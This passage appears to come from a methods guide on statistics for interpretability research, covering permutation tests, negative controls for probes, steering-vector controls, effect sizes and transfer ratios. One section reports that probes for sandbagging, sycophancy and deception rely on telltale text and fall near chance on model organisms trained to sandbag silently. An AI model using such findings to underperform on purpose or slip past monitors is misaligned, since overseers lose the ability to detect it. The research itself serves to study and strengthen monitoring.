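This test doesn't need an estimate of the variance between folds, so it avoids the problem that Bengio and Grandvalet identified. Every shuffled analysis uses the same overlapping training sets and, like the permutation test on the maximum, repeats the whole search, so the shuffled scores reflect both the overlap and the search.

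The shuffling must preserve any grouping in the data. Suppose the 100 items were 50 questions, each with one honest and one dishonest answer. Both answers to a question would have to stay in the same fold, and the researcher would randomly choose whether to swap the two labels within each question. Shuffling labels across all 100 items would create questions with two honest answers, which the real data never contain.

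A p-value of 0.005 shows that the activations carry information about the labels in this dataset, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. If the probe classifies 75 of the 100 items correctly, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 66% to 82%, even before allowing for dependence between folds. This accuracy is an estimate for the whole procedure rather than for one probe, since the five outer folds may choose five different layers. To obtain one probe for later use, the researcher reruns the inner search on all 100 items and uses the nested score to estimate that probe's accuracy on new items from the same source.

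To support a claim about new datasets, nested cross-validation has to hold out whole datasets in the outer loop and choose the layer in the inner loop by holding out each remaining dataset in turn. This is impossible with only 100 items from a single dataset, however they are divided into folds.

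## Experiments with negative controls: what a result must beat

Even with a careful data split, a probe can succeed on new items for reasons unrelated to the claim. To check for this, researchers run negative controls, in which they repeat the analysis in a setting where the claimed effect cannot exist and record the score. The real result has to beat that score, which is often well above chance. On Fomin's benchmark, for example, each prompt's source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

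Any large enough change to a model's activations alters its output, so a steering experiment must show more than a change in output.

### Four controls for probes

A *shuffled-label* control, as in the permutation test with 200 shuffles, shows how high a score can get through overfitting or picking the best of many results. It can't expose a confound, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else about the items, including their source and wording. For example, a probe that detects malicious prompts by recognising their source would easily beat this control.

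Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced *control tasks* for probes that label individual words, for example with their part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe labels 97% of words correctly on the real task and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and nonlinear probes did about equally well at parts of speech, but nonlinear probes did much better on the control task, which is another reason to prefer linear probes.

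Control tasks are harder to apply to labels for whole texts, because a probe cannot have memorised the label of a new text. In the running example, a researcher could give each of the ten question wordings a random label. A probe that predicts these labels on new questions is recognising the wording.

In a *random-network* control, the researcher keeps the model's architecture, replaces its trained weights with random numbers, and trains a probe on the resulting activations. This shows how much of a probe's score comes from information that was already in the input and passed through the layers.

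In a *text-only* control, the researcher trains a classifier on the text instead of the activations, for instance on counts of words and short phrases, with the same data splits as the probe. Wang and colleagues (2025) used this control in *False Sense of Security*, which re-examined probes that detect harmful inputs. They found that classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well as the probes, and in further experiments they traced the probes' success to trigger words and the way instructions were phrased.

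| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | overfitting, or choosing the best of many layers | the probe detects something that goes along with the label |
| Control task | the probe memorised words or templates | the model encodes the label but doesn't use it |
| Random network | the input alone supplied the information | training made the label easier to read, but the model doesn't use it |
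| Text-only classifier | simple features of the text are enough | the probe detects a more complex feature of the text |

How much a text-only control matters depends on the claim. If a company wants to use a probe as a monitor, and a text classifier does equally well, there is little reason to use the probe unless it is cheaper to run. If the claim is about what the model represents, a tie is harder to interpret, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

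### Turning controls into a p-value

The p-value formula for shuffled labels works for any kind of control. If b of K controls do at least as well as the real result, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + K).

If the real result were no different from the K controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all K + 1 results. It would come first with probability 1/(K + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With five random vectors, the minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the steering vector has 100 times the effect of any of them. A study needs at least 19 controls to reach a p-value of 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

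A researcher with only five random vectors can assume that the effects of random vectors follow a bell curve. The real effect must then be at least about 3.0 standard deviations from the average of the five to be significant at the two-sided 0.05 level. As with the t-test on five models, five values are too few to check that assumption.

Shuffled labels and other controls must go through every step of the real analysis, including any search over layers. The p-value applies only to the model and test items in the study, however many controls there are.

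### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. The researchers replaced all the weights in BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They then averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative.

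The researchers first reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation (principal components) and tested whether each component correlated with the label. Several did, at p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, any correlation stronger than about 0.11 passes that threshold, and about one component in 20 will pass by chance. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

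They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and its cross-validated accuracy was above chance. A correction for multiple tests won't necessarily remove this result, because the activations of a random network contain information about the review. The network gives each word fragment a random vector and uses the same vector every time the fragment occurs. The average over a sentence therefore still depends on its words, and a linear probe can learn that the vector for "boring" tends to go with negative reviews.

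An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with 100 randomised copies on three tasks, each with ten-fold cross-validation. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

For *sentiment*, the researchers used 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test could easily miss an advantage of a point or two, and the result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment in training.

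The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences from news text. All the layers looked informative compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Compared with the random networks, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller.

For *places*, they used a probe to predict latitude and longitude from the representations of place names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The trained embeddings, before any layer had processed them, gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. For the control, they kept these embeddings and randomised only the layers. R² then fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers gave a slightly higher R² than the embeddings. In the final layers, the trained model was about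 25 standard deviations above the control.

The difference in R² was modest, but it amounted to many standard deviations because the random copies varied very little. The Monte Carlo p-value would be 0.0099 for any result that beat all 100 copies, however large the difference. A paper should therefore report the difference itself, along with the p-value and the number of standard deviations.

### What beating a random network shows

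One could object that this control is unfair because random networks preserve information about the input. BERT needs to represent which words are in a sentence, and a word's identity often determines its part of speech. The trained model may still contain and use this information even if a random network also preserves it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point and treats the trained model's gain over the random network as the quantity of interest, because that gain separates what the model computes from what was already in the input.

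Beating the random network shows that training made the label easier to read from the activations, but the model may still not use the label. Training on text makes many properties easier to read, including some that have little to do with the task. To show that the model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, the evaluation-awareness probes of Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues detected test prompts fairly well but had little effect when used for steering.

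Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the test on places, isolates what the layers add. Randomising a single block tests that block's contribution, and comparing with a partly trained version of the model shows what later training added.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a control that takes little compute. They are no use for testing a linear probe that the researcher retrains after the rotation, because retraining can rotate the probe's weights in the same way and, with an ordinary penalty on their size, reach exactly the same accuracy. Every control would then match the real result, so the p-value would be 1. Rotations are more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because those claims depend on the coordinates.

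### Four failure modes and a reporting procedure

The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation of a neural network can fail. *Estimation error* covers variation between random seeds, datasets or settings, and failure to correct for multiple tests. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, for example because the researcher used a linear probe for a property that the model encodes nonlinearly. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A *mismatch between estimand and claim* occurs when researchers measure one thing and claim another, for example when they show that a probe can read a concept and conclude that the model computes it. The random BERT example combines estimation error with this mismatch.

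The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems, and they illustrate it with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that only A affects the output, but setting A to 0 suggests the same about B. Comparing the network with random ones would not resolve this ambiguity. However, when the input is 0, setting either node to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both nodes affect it.

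Their reporting procedure has six steps:

1. State the behaviour and inputs to be explained, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains under the best explanation.
3. Check whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report all of them if it supports several.
4. Give the uncertainty, for example with a bootstrap or a comparison across seeds and datasets.
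5. Test the result against explicit controls, such as random networks or shuffled labels.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain open.

The procedure doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a control that is easy to beat. In the sentiment test, the same trained layers pass easily when compared with random guessing but fail when compared with random networks. Naming the control lets readers judge how strong the evidence from a pass is.

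### Removing telltale text

Safety researchers want probes that detect misbehaviour even when the text gives no sign of it. But test sets often contain strong signs, such as a system prompt that tells the model to behave badly or reasoning in which the model describes its plan. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing such text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting, for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias.

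If the researcher filters a telltale sentence out of the probe's input but leaves it in the model's input, later tokens can still carry information about it, because attention moves information between tokens. Deleting the sentence from the model's input avoids this, but the model may then no longer misbehave.

The researchers therefore also trained *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to show a behaviour, in this case without mentioning it in their output. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Only about a third of the AUROC above chance remained for bias, and almost none for sandbagging.

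The missing text may not explain the whole loss. Training a model organism changes its weights, so a probe from another version of the model may fail because the activations have shifted. One could check this by giving the model organism prompts that contain telltale text. If the probe worked on those, the shift in activations could not be the main problem. Still, the results show that an AUROC of 0.89 on text with obvious signs of sandbagging is a poor guide to performance without them.

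### Random directions for steering

The usual control for a steering vector is a random direction, scaled to the same length and added at the same layer. If random vectors change the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the effect is a general disturbance of the model. But equal length does not guarantee equal disturbance, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

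Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, matched the disturbance instead, much as Sadeghi and Becker did. They adjusted each vector's strength until the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, was between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. They set these strengths without looking at the behaviour they wanted to test.

Their steering vector was a difference of means meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. It raised the preferred answer's score by 4.23 on average over 128 test questions. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

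- *isotropic* vectors, which point in any direction with equal probability;
- vectors drawn at random from the eight directions in which the activations vary most;
- *sign-randomised* vectors, built from the same pairs of prompts as the real one, but with a coin flip deciding which prompt in each pair counts as positive.

They had registered in advance that the average effect had to beat all three kinds of negative control at the 0.01 level, after Holm's correction for three comparisons.

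| Control vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Controls at or above 4.23 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| From the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 |

An earlier run with 100 vectors of each kind could not have met the criterion, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 of each, the vector passed against two kinds of control and narrowly failed against the third, the sign-randomised vectors. It would have passed against all three at the 0.05 level.

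The isotropic vectors had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's. In this model, an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would therefore produce about a quarter of the steering vector's apparent success.

Luo and colleagues also required that steering not badly harm the questions where it worked worst. They compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, which was −1.50, with the same statistic for the controls. It was not significantly better than the statistic for any of the three kinds of control (p between 0.79 and 0.97). They did not measure the power of this part of the test, so failing it is weak evidence that steering has harmful side effects.

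### Why sign-randomised vectors are hard to beat

A sign-randomised vector is a weaker control than it looks because it often points in nearly the same direction as the real vector. It comes from the same prompts and the same calculation, with only the labels scrambled. Suppose every pair of prompts gave the same difference d. Flipping some signs would leave a shorter multiple of d, pointing either forwards or backwards. Once the researcher rescales it to the required strength, the control is either the real vector or its opposite.

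Real differences vary from pair to pair, and a short calculation shows how much overlap to expect. Let u be the real vector's direction, scaled to length 1, and dᵢ the difference for pair i. After random sign flips, the part of the average that lies along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the n pairs. The average as a whole has a typical length of rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical cosine similarity between the control and the real vector:

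A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|).

The √n cancels, so adding more pairs does not reduce the overlap between a steering vector and its sign-randomised controls. The controls resemble the vector more when the pairs are more consistent, even though consistency is usually a good sign for a steering vector.

Luo and colleagues computed A = 0.61 for their vector. The measured cosines between the sign-randomised vectors and the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for the isotropic vectors. A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine above 0.5, and all four that matched or beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. In simulations of 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the cosines of sign-randomised vectors had a standard deviation of at least 0.44. All 21 combinations used models from two related Qwen series, so the overlap could be smaller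 in other models.

Despite this overlap, the p-value of 0.0156 is valid if, without a real effect, either prompt in a pair was equally likely to be the positive one. But the overlap changes how to interpret a failure, because the real vector has to outperform slightly altered copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines, neither of which requires running the model again.

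In their data, control vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Nearly all isotropic vectors are almost perpendicular to the real one, so beating them can't show that the researchers have found the one right direction.

In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped exactly half the signs in every block of 16 pairs. This cancels the part of the difference that all pairs share, which should reduce the overlap, but it also weakens the justification for the p-value. The real vector has all positive signs, and this procedure never produces that arrangement, so the real vector is no longer interchangeable with its controls even when there is no effect.

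That experiment used 512 test items and 999 vectors of each kind. A vector for switching from English to French passed the whole test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The French result serves as a positive control, because failures would be meaningless if no vector could pass the test. However, none of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that slightly relaxed the assumption that prompts are interchangeable.

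### Prompts that call for the opposite behaviour

A vector that reduces sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong without making it contradict users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, writing one prompt for each in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models and scored each model's answers in two ways.

Steering raised the score for correcting wrong users in all four cases, so a study that tested only wrong users would have reported four successes. But in three of the cases, steering also lowered the score of the correct answer by between 0.13 and 0.29 when the user was right. This suggests that the vector makes the model more likely to disagree with users, rather than more truthful.

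Human ratings of free-text answers led to a different conclusion. In DeepSeek, where both scoring methods had suggested that steering made the model more contrary in general, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points when users were wrong and did not measurably reduce it when they were right. In Qwen, the gain when users were wrong was 2 points and not statistically significant.

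Researchers who want to extend a claim to a new setting also need to repeat the controls there. On a new set of 1,024 factual claims, steering moved Qwen's scores in the right direction but did not measurably improve its accuracy, and it moved Gemma-3-27B's scores in the wrong direction. Steering did not beat all the controls in any of the three models tested.

### Relabelled answers

Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions in which the desired answer is labelled with a particular letter. A vector built from such questions may raise the probability of that letter regardless of the answer it labels. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the vector fixed and changing the letters.

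They used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is labelled taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. They built steering vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they tested the vectors on new questions, using all six ways of assigning the letters to the meanings. For each assignment, they measured how far steering moved the score towards the original target letter and how far towards the target meaning.

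| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the target meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The values are averages over four models, minus the average effect of random vectors of the same length. A shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter over the alternative by about 100, which looks like excellent control. But over the five new assignments, the average shift was 3.39 towards the letter and only 0.29 towards the meaning. The vector would seem to transfer to any dataset that put the target answer under the same letter.

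Gao and colleagues then independently varied three things: the meaning of each symbol, the set of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) and the order of the options on the page. This gave 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conditions. The original target's place in the list of symbols counts as the same whether its symbol is C, Z or 3, because each comes third in its set.

| Model | Shift towards the meaning | Shift towards the symbol | Shift towards the row on the page |
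|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

In three models, the vector mainly moved the symbol, while in Qwen it moved the meaning more. The effect on symbols was much weaker for symbols not used to build the vector. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 for A/B/C to 0.97 for X/Y/Z and 0.32 for 1/2/3, so most of it was specific to A/B/C.

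The researchers identified the few directions to which the model's preference between letters is most sensitive. The part of the steering vector in those directions accounted for 15% of its squared length but 96% of its effect on the letters, while the rest of the vector accounted for about 1% of the effect. When they built the vector from activations recorded before the question and options appeared, the effect on the letters almost vanished. But the already small shift towards the meaning also shrank, so using earlier activations did not solve the problem.

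Other datasets gave mixed results. On MNLI, a benchmark of logical relations between sentences, three models again followed the letters more than the meaning, and Qwen did the reverse. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the models on average followed the meaning more than the letters under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues used different layers and a different strength for that dataset, so the data may not explain the different result.

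### Five random vectors and clustered intervals

Gao and colleagues used only five random vectors of matched length in their main analysis, too few for a Monte Carlo p-value below 1/6. They used these vectors to subtract the average effect of a random disturbance, which takes fewer vectors than a significance test. For the original letters, the choice of random vector hardly affected the standardised effect, which ranged from 4.84 to 5.06. A claim that the steering vector beats random directions at the 0.05 level would still need either more random vectors or the bell-curve assumption.

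The researchers calculated their confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, resampling whole groups of questions because many describe the same behaviour in the same setting. Compared with intervals that treat question pairs as independent, the clustered ones were 1.09 times as wide for the relabelling test, 1.21 times for the test with 108 conditions and 1.30 times for the analysis of the vector's parts. A factor of 1.30 corresponds to a design effect of 1.30², or about 1.7, so 1,000 pairs would give about as much precision as 590 independent ones. Clustering changed none of the 63 decisions about whether an interval excluded zero.

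Clustering mattered little here because the effects were large compared with their errors, but other studies may still need it. The intervals treat the four models as fixed. With three models following the symbols and one following the meaning, a sign-flip test across models can't come close to significance.

### Building a vector that depends less on the letters

Gao and colleagues also used the relabellings to try to reduce the vector's effect on letters. They built a vector under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six and scaled the result to the original length. Each letter stands for each meaning equally often, so much of the effect on letters cancels. In the test with 108 conditions, the averaged vector affected the meaning more than the symbol in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and affected both almost equally in Mistral.

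With the original letters, the average shift dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, so a standard evaluation would have rated the new vector much worse. When the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of letters, the shift rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The researchers built the vector from the same six assignments they used in the 108 conditions, so the test with words is the more independent check.

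Steering effects can also be checked in free text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for two Llama 2 models by having three judge models grade free-text answers from 0 to 10. The refusal vector strongly raised the score of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but the free-text grade for refusal changed by −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it raised the free-text grade by 1.11. The judges' grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample of 180 answers, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the difference between multiple-choice and free-text results.

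## Re-tests of steering across behaviours and prompts: which effect sizes to report

A steering vector that beats its controls has an effect, but readers also need to know how large the effect is, how many inputs it reaches and what damage comes with it. An average alone doesn't fully show any of these. When researchers re-tested steering on dozens of behaviours, they found cases where the average effect was positive even though a third of the inputs had moved the wrong way.

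### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets in two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets contain 1,000 questions that a language model wrote about a trait or belief. They used 40% of each dataset to build the steering vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing, and computed steerability for each test question.

In the datasets with the highest typical steerability, the questions' steerability values formed one broad cluster around a positive value. In some other datasets they formed two clusters, sometimes with one negative, meaning that steering towards the behaviour made it less likely. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were.

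The answer format explains part of this. Every question has answers A and B, and the researchers randomised which letter marked the target behaviour so that the vector would not just encode a letter. Even so, steering worked better towards B in some datasets and towards A in others. If a vector raises the logit difference for the target behaviour by 1 and also favours B over A by 2, whatever the letters mean, the effect is +3 when B is the target and −1 when A is. The average of +1 looks like a success, although half the inputs are anti-steerable. Balancing the training data doesn't prevent this, so a study should report the effect separately for each letter.

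Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets from the same collection, using seven kinds of prompt to build the vectors. All seven had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on roughly one input in three, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The study used only Llama 2-7B-Chat, so it supports the earlier result only for that model.

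The two studies define an anti-steerable input differently. Tan and colleagues fit a line over seven strengths and look for a negative slope, while Braun and colleagues compare one strength with no steering. An input whose response first rises and then falls may count as anti-steerable under only one definition.

A share of 50% is also ambiguous, because the vector may have almost no effect, with results scattered around zero, or it may have strong effects in opposite directions on two kinds of input. Readers can tell these apart only if the paper shows the distribution, as a histogram or at least as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The share also needs a confidence interval, because with 500 test questions an observed 33% is compatible with a true share of 29% to 37%.

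If the outcome comes from sampled text instead of logits, some answers will change between runs even without steering. The share of changes in the wrong direction between two unsteered runs is then the baseline.

### Predicting which behaviours steer reliably

Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training activations are associated with reliable steering. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples. The other is the distance between the positive and negative activations along the vector, measured in standard deviations. Datasets with high values had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. They computed both properties on training questions and the effects on separate test questions, so noise in shared questions can't explain the association. Braun's master's thesis reports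 the same two predictors using the same model and collection of datasets, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to have found the opposite. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers from 0 to 100. The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average grade (p = 0.756), and they concluded that separation is almost useless for predicting success.

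That conclusion rests on 50 behaviours, which give 80% power only for correlations of about 0.39 or more. Power falls to 56% for a true correlation of 0.3 and 28% for 0.2. The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.045 runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

The result doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the size of the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread, and they describe that gap as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. Their outcome was the grade under steering, not the change from the unsteered model, so a model that is already agreeable will get a high grade for agreeableness even if the vector does nothing.

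### Raw and standardised effects

The raw effect is the steered result minus the unsteered result on the same inputs, in the units of the outcome. In the study of reasoning faithfulness by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, the outcome is whether the model's reasoning mentions a planted hint. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, steering Gemma-3 12B on 139 GPQA questions added a mention in 22% of texts and removed one in 16%. The raw effect is +6 percentage points. If g is the share that gained and l the share that lost, the standard error is

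√([g + l − (g − l)²]/n),

which is 5.2 points here, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +16. For a hint presented as an unethical insider tip, 28% gained and 9% lost. The effect was +18 points, with an interval of about 8 to 28. The two hints differ far more in net effect than in how many texts steering changed.

A standardised effect is the raw effect divided by a standard deviation. It allows comparisons between outcomes on different scales, but its size depends on which standard deviation the researcher chooses. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 1 on average. If the unsteered logit differences have a standard deviation of 4 across questions and the steering effects have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is 0.25 using the first standard deviation and 1.0 using the second. A more uniform set of test questions would raise the first figure without any change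 in the steering vector. Papers should therefore report the raw effect first and state which standard deviation they used to calculate any standardised effect.

Dividing the mean effect by the standard deviation of the effects gives a standardised effect, d, that can be used to estimate the anti-steerable share, meaning the share of inputs that move the wrong way. If the effects follow a bell curve, this share is Φ(−d). A share of one in three corresponds to d = 0.43, and the range of 3% to 50% corresponds to values of d from 1.9 down to 0. The formula fails when the inputs form two clusters. In the example with letters A and B, d is 0.5 and the formula predicts 31%, but the true share is 50%. Researchers should therefore count the inputs that move the wrong way instead of relying on the formula.

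### The curve over strengths, and its costs

Bas and Novak varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20. The target trait became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, almost to zero at the highest coefficients. A straight line fitted through such an inverted U can have a slope near zero even if the vector works well at moderate strength. The slope can also be near zero when the effect is constant. For Gemma-3 12B, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found an effect of about +7 points at strengths 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so a line through those three points would be nearly flat despite the effect. They couldn't tell at what strength the effect begins.

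Averaging over steering strengths also distorts estimates of side effects. Bas and Novak report a mean coherence of 49.3 with steering, against about 88 for models that were only prompted to show the trait. The steering figure covers all trials, so if those include the strongest coefficients, it overstates the loss of coherence at a sensible setting.

Averaging over behaviours can also hide large differences between them. For misaligned behaviours as a group, steering scored 71.3 and prompting the same model scored 69.4, but steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points relative to prompting and lowered the score for psychopathy. For public figures, the averages were 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting.

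*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of steering's effects and side effects, testing 23 methods in two Gemma-2 models with 15 measures. A judge model graded how clearly each answer expressed a target concept, from 0 to 2. Other measures covered fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. Both effects and side effects generally grew as steering strength increased. No activation-steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model did without also causing more side effects. In the larger model, for instance, one learned method raised the concept grade by 1.30 points, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

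In that average, an improvement on one measure offsets a loss on another, so a paper should also report each measure separately. The clearest plot has the target effect on one axis and a side effect on the other, with one point per steering strength. Readers can then compare two methods at the same level of side effect.

Missing data can also hide the harmful side effects of steering. Bas and Novak dropped an answer when the judge model refused to grade it or put too little probability on any number. If strong steering produces more ungradable text, the average describes only the gradable answers. Researchers should report the number of dropped answers next to each result, for both steered and unsteered text.

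### Detection rates for probes

AUROC has a similar weakness as an effect size for probes, because it sums up performance over all thresholds, while a monitoring system runs at one. Operators usually need few false alarms. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate:

| AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
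|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

When positive and negative scores have different spreads, AUROC doesn't even determine which of two probes detects more positives at a given false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 detects about 4% of positives if the positive scores have half the spread of the negative ones, 30% if the spreads are equal, and 61% if the positive scores have twice the spread.

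The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is harder to estimate than AUROC. With 200 negative examples, the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the two or three highest-scoring ones. Even with 1,000 negatives, 10 false alarms are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. AUROC uses all the examples and is steadier in small samples, so a study should report both AUROC and the detection rate. For a transfer claim, the researcher should fix the threshold on the original data and also report the false-alarm rate it produces in the new setting.

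The frequency of the misbehaviour also matters. If one text in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that detects half of the deceptive texts at a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about 5 correct alarms and 100 false ones in every 10,000 texts.

### The transfer ratio and its interval

Tan and colleagues use a *transfer ratio*, which divides the effect of a vector taken from another setting by the effect of the target setting's own vector, both measured in the target setting. Yang and colleagues use *retention*, which divides the improvement from steering on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by the same method's improvement in English.

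The two ratios can be very different. In Gemma-3 12B, native vectors raised mentions of the professor's hint by 26 points on MMLU and by 6 on GPQA. If a vector from MMLU gained 6 points on GPQA, its transfer ratio would be 1 (6/6) but its retention would be only 0.23 (6/26). It would work as well as GPQA's own vector, and its retention would be low only because GPQA is hard to steer. Someone deploying a vector needs to know its retention, while someone testing whether it captures something general needs the transfer ratio.

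The numerator and denominator both contain errors. To find a 95% interval for the ratio R, one can use Fieller's method. Let B be the borrowed effect and N the native effect, with variances V_B and V_N and covariance C. The interval contains every R for which

(B − R·N)² ≤ 1.96² × (V_B + R²·V_N − 2R·C).

Each effect in the next table has a standard error of 4 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both effects are measured against the same unsteered run.

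| Native effect (points) | Borrowed effect (points) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 1.18 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 | −0.06 to 2.36 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | any value |

The ratio is the same in every row, but it is informative about transfer only in the first. When the native effect is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the ratio's interval has no finite limits, because the data can't rule out a denominator of zero. This happens on GPQA, where the native effect is 6 points with a standard error of 5.2. The two effects and their difference are a better summary of that result than the ratio.

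Dropping cases with a weak native effect, as Tan and colleagues do, avoids the worst of this problem but introduces a small bias. Cases near the cut-off are kept more often when noise has raised their measured native effect, so their ratios are too low. Researchers can prevent this bias by applying the filter to one half of the test items and computing the ratio on the other half.

Averaging ratios over datasets gives great weight to those with small denominators. Suppose the native effects on three datasets are 20, 20 and 1, and the borrowed effects are 15, 15 and 4. The ratios of borrowed to native effect average 1.83, which suggests that borrowed vectors work better than native ones, but the total borrowed effect divided by the total native effect is 0.83.

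### Transfer that follows the target setting

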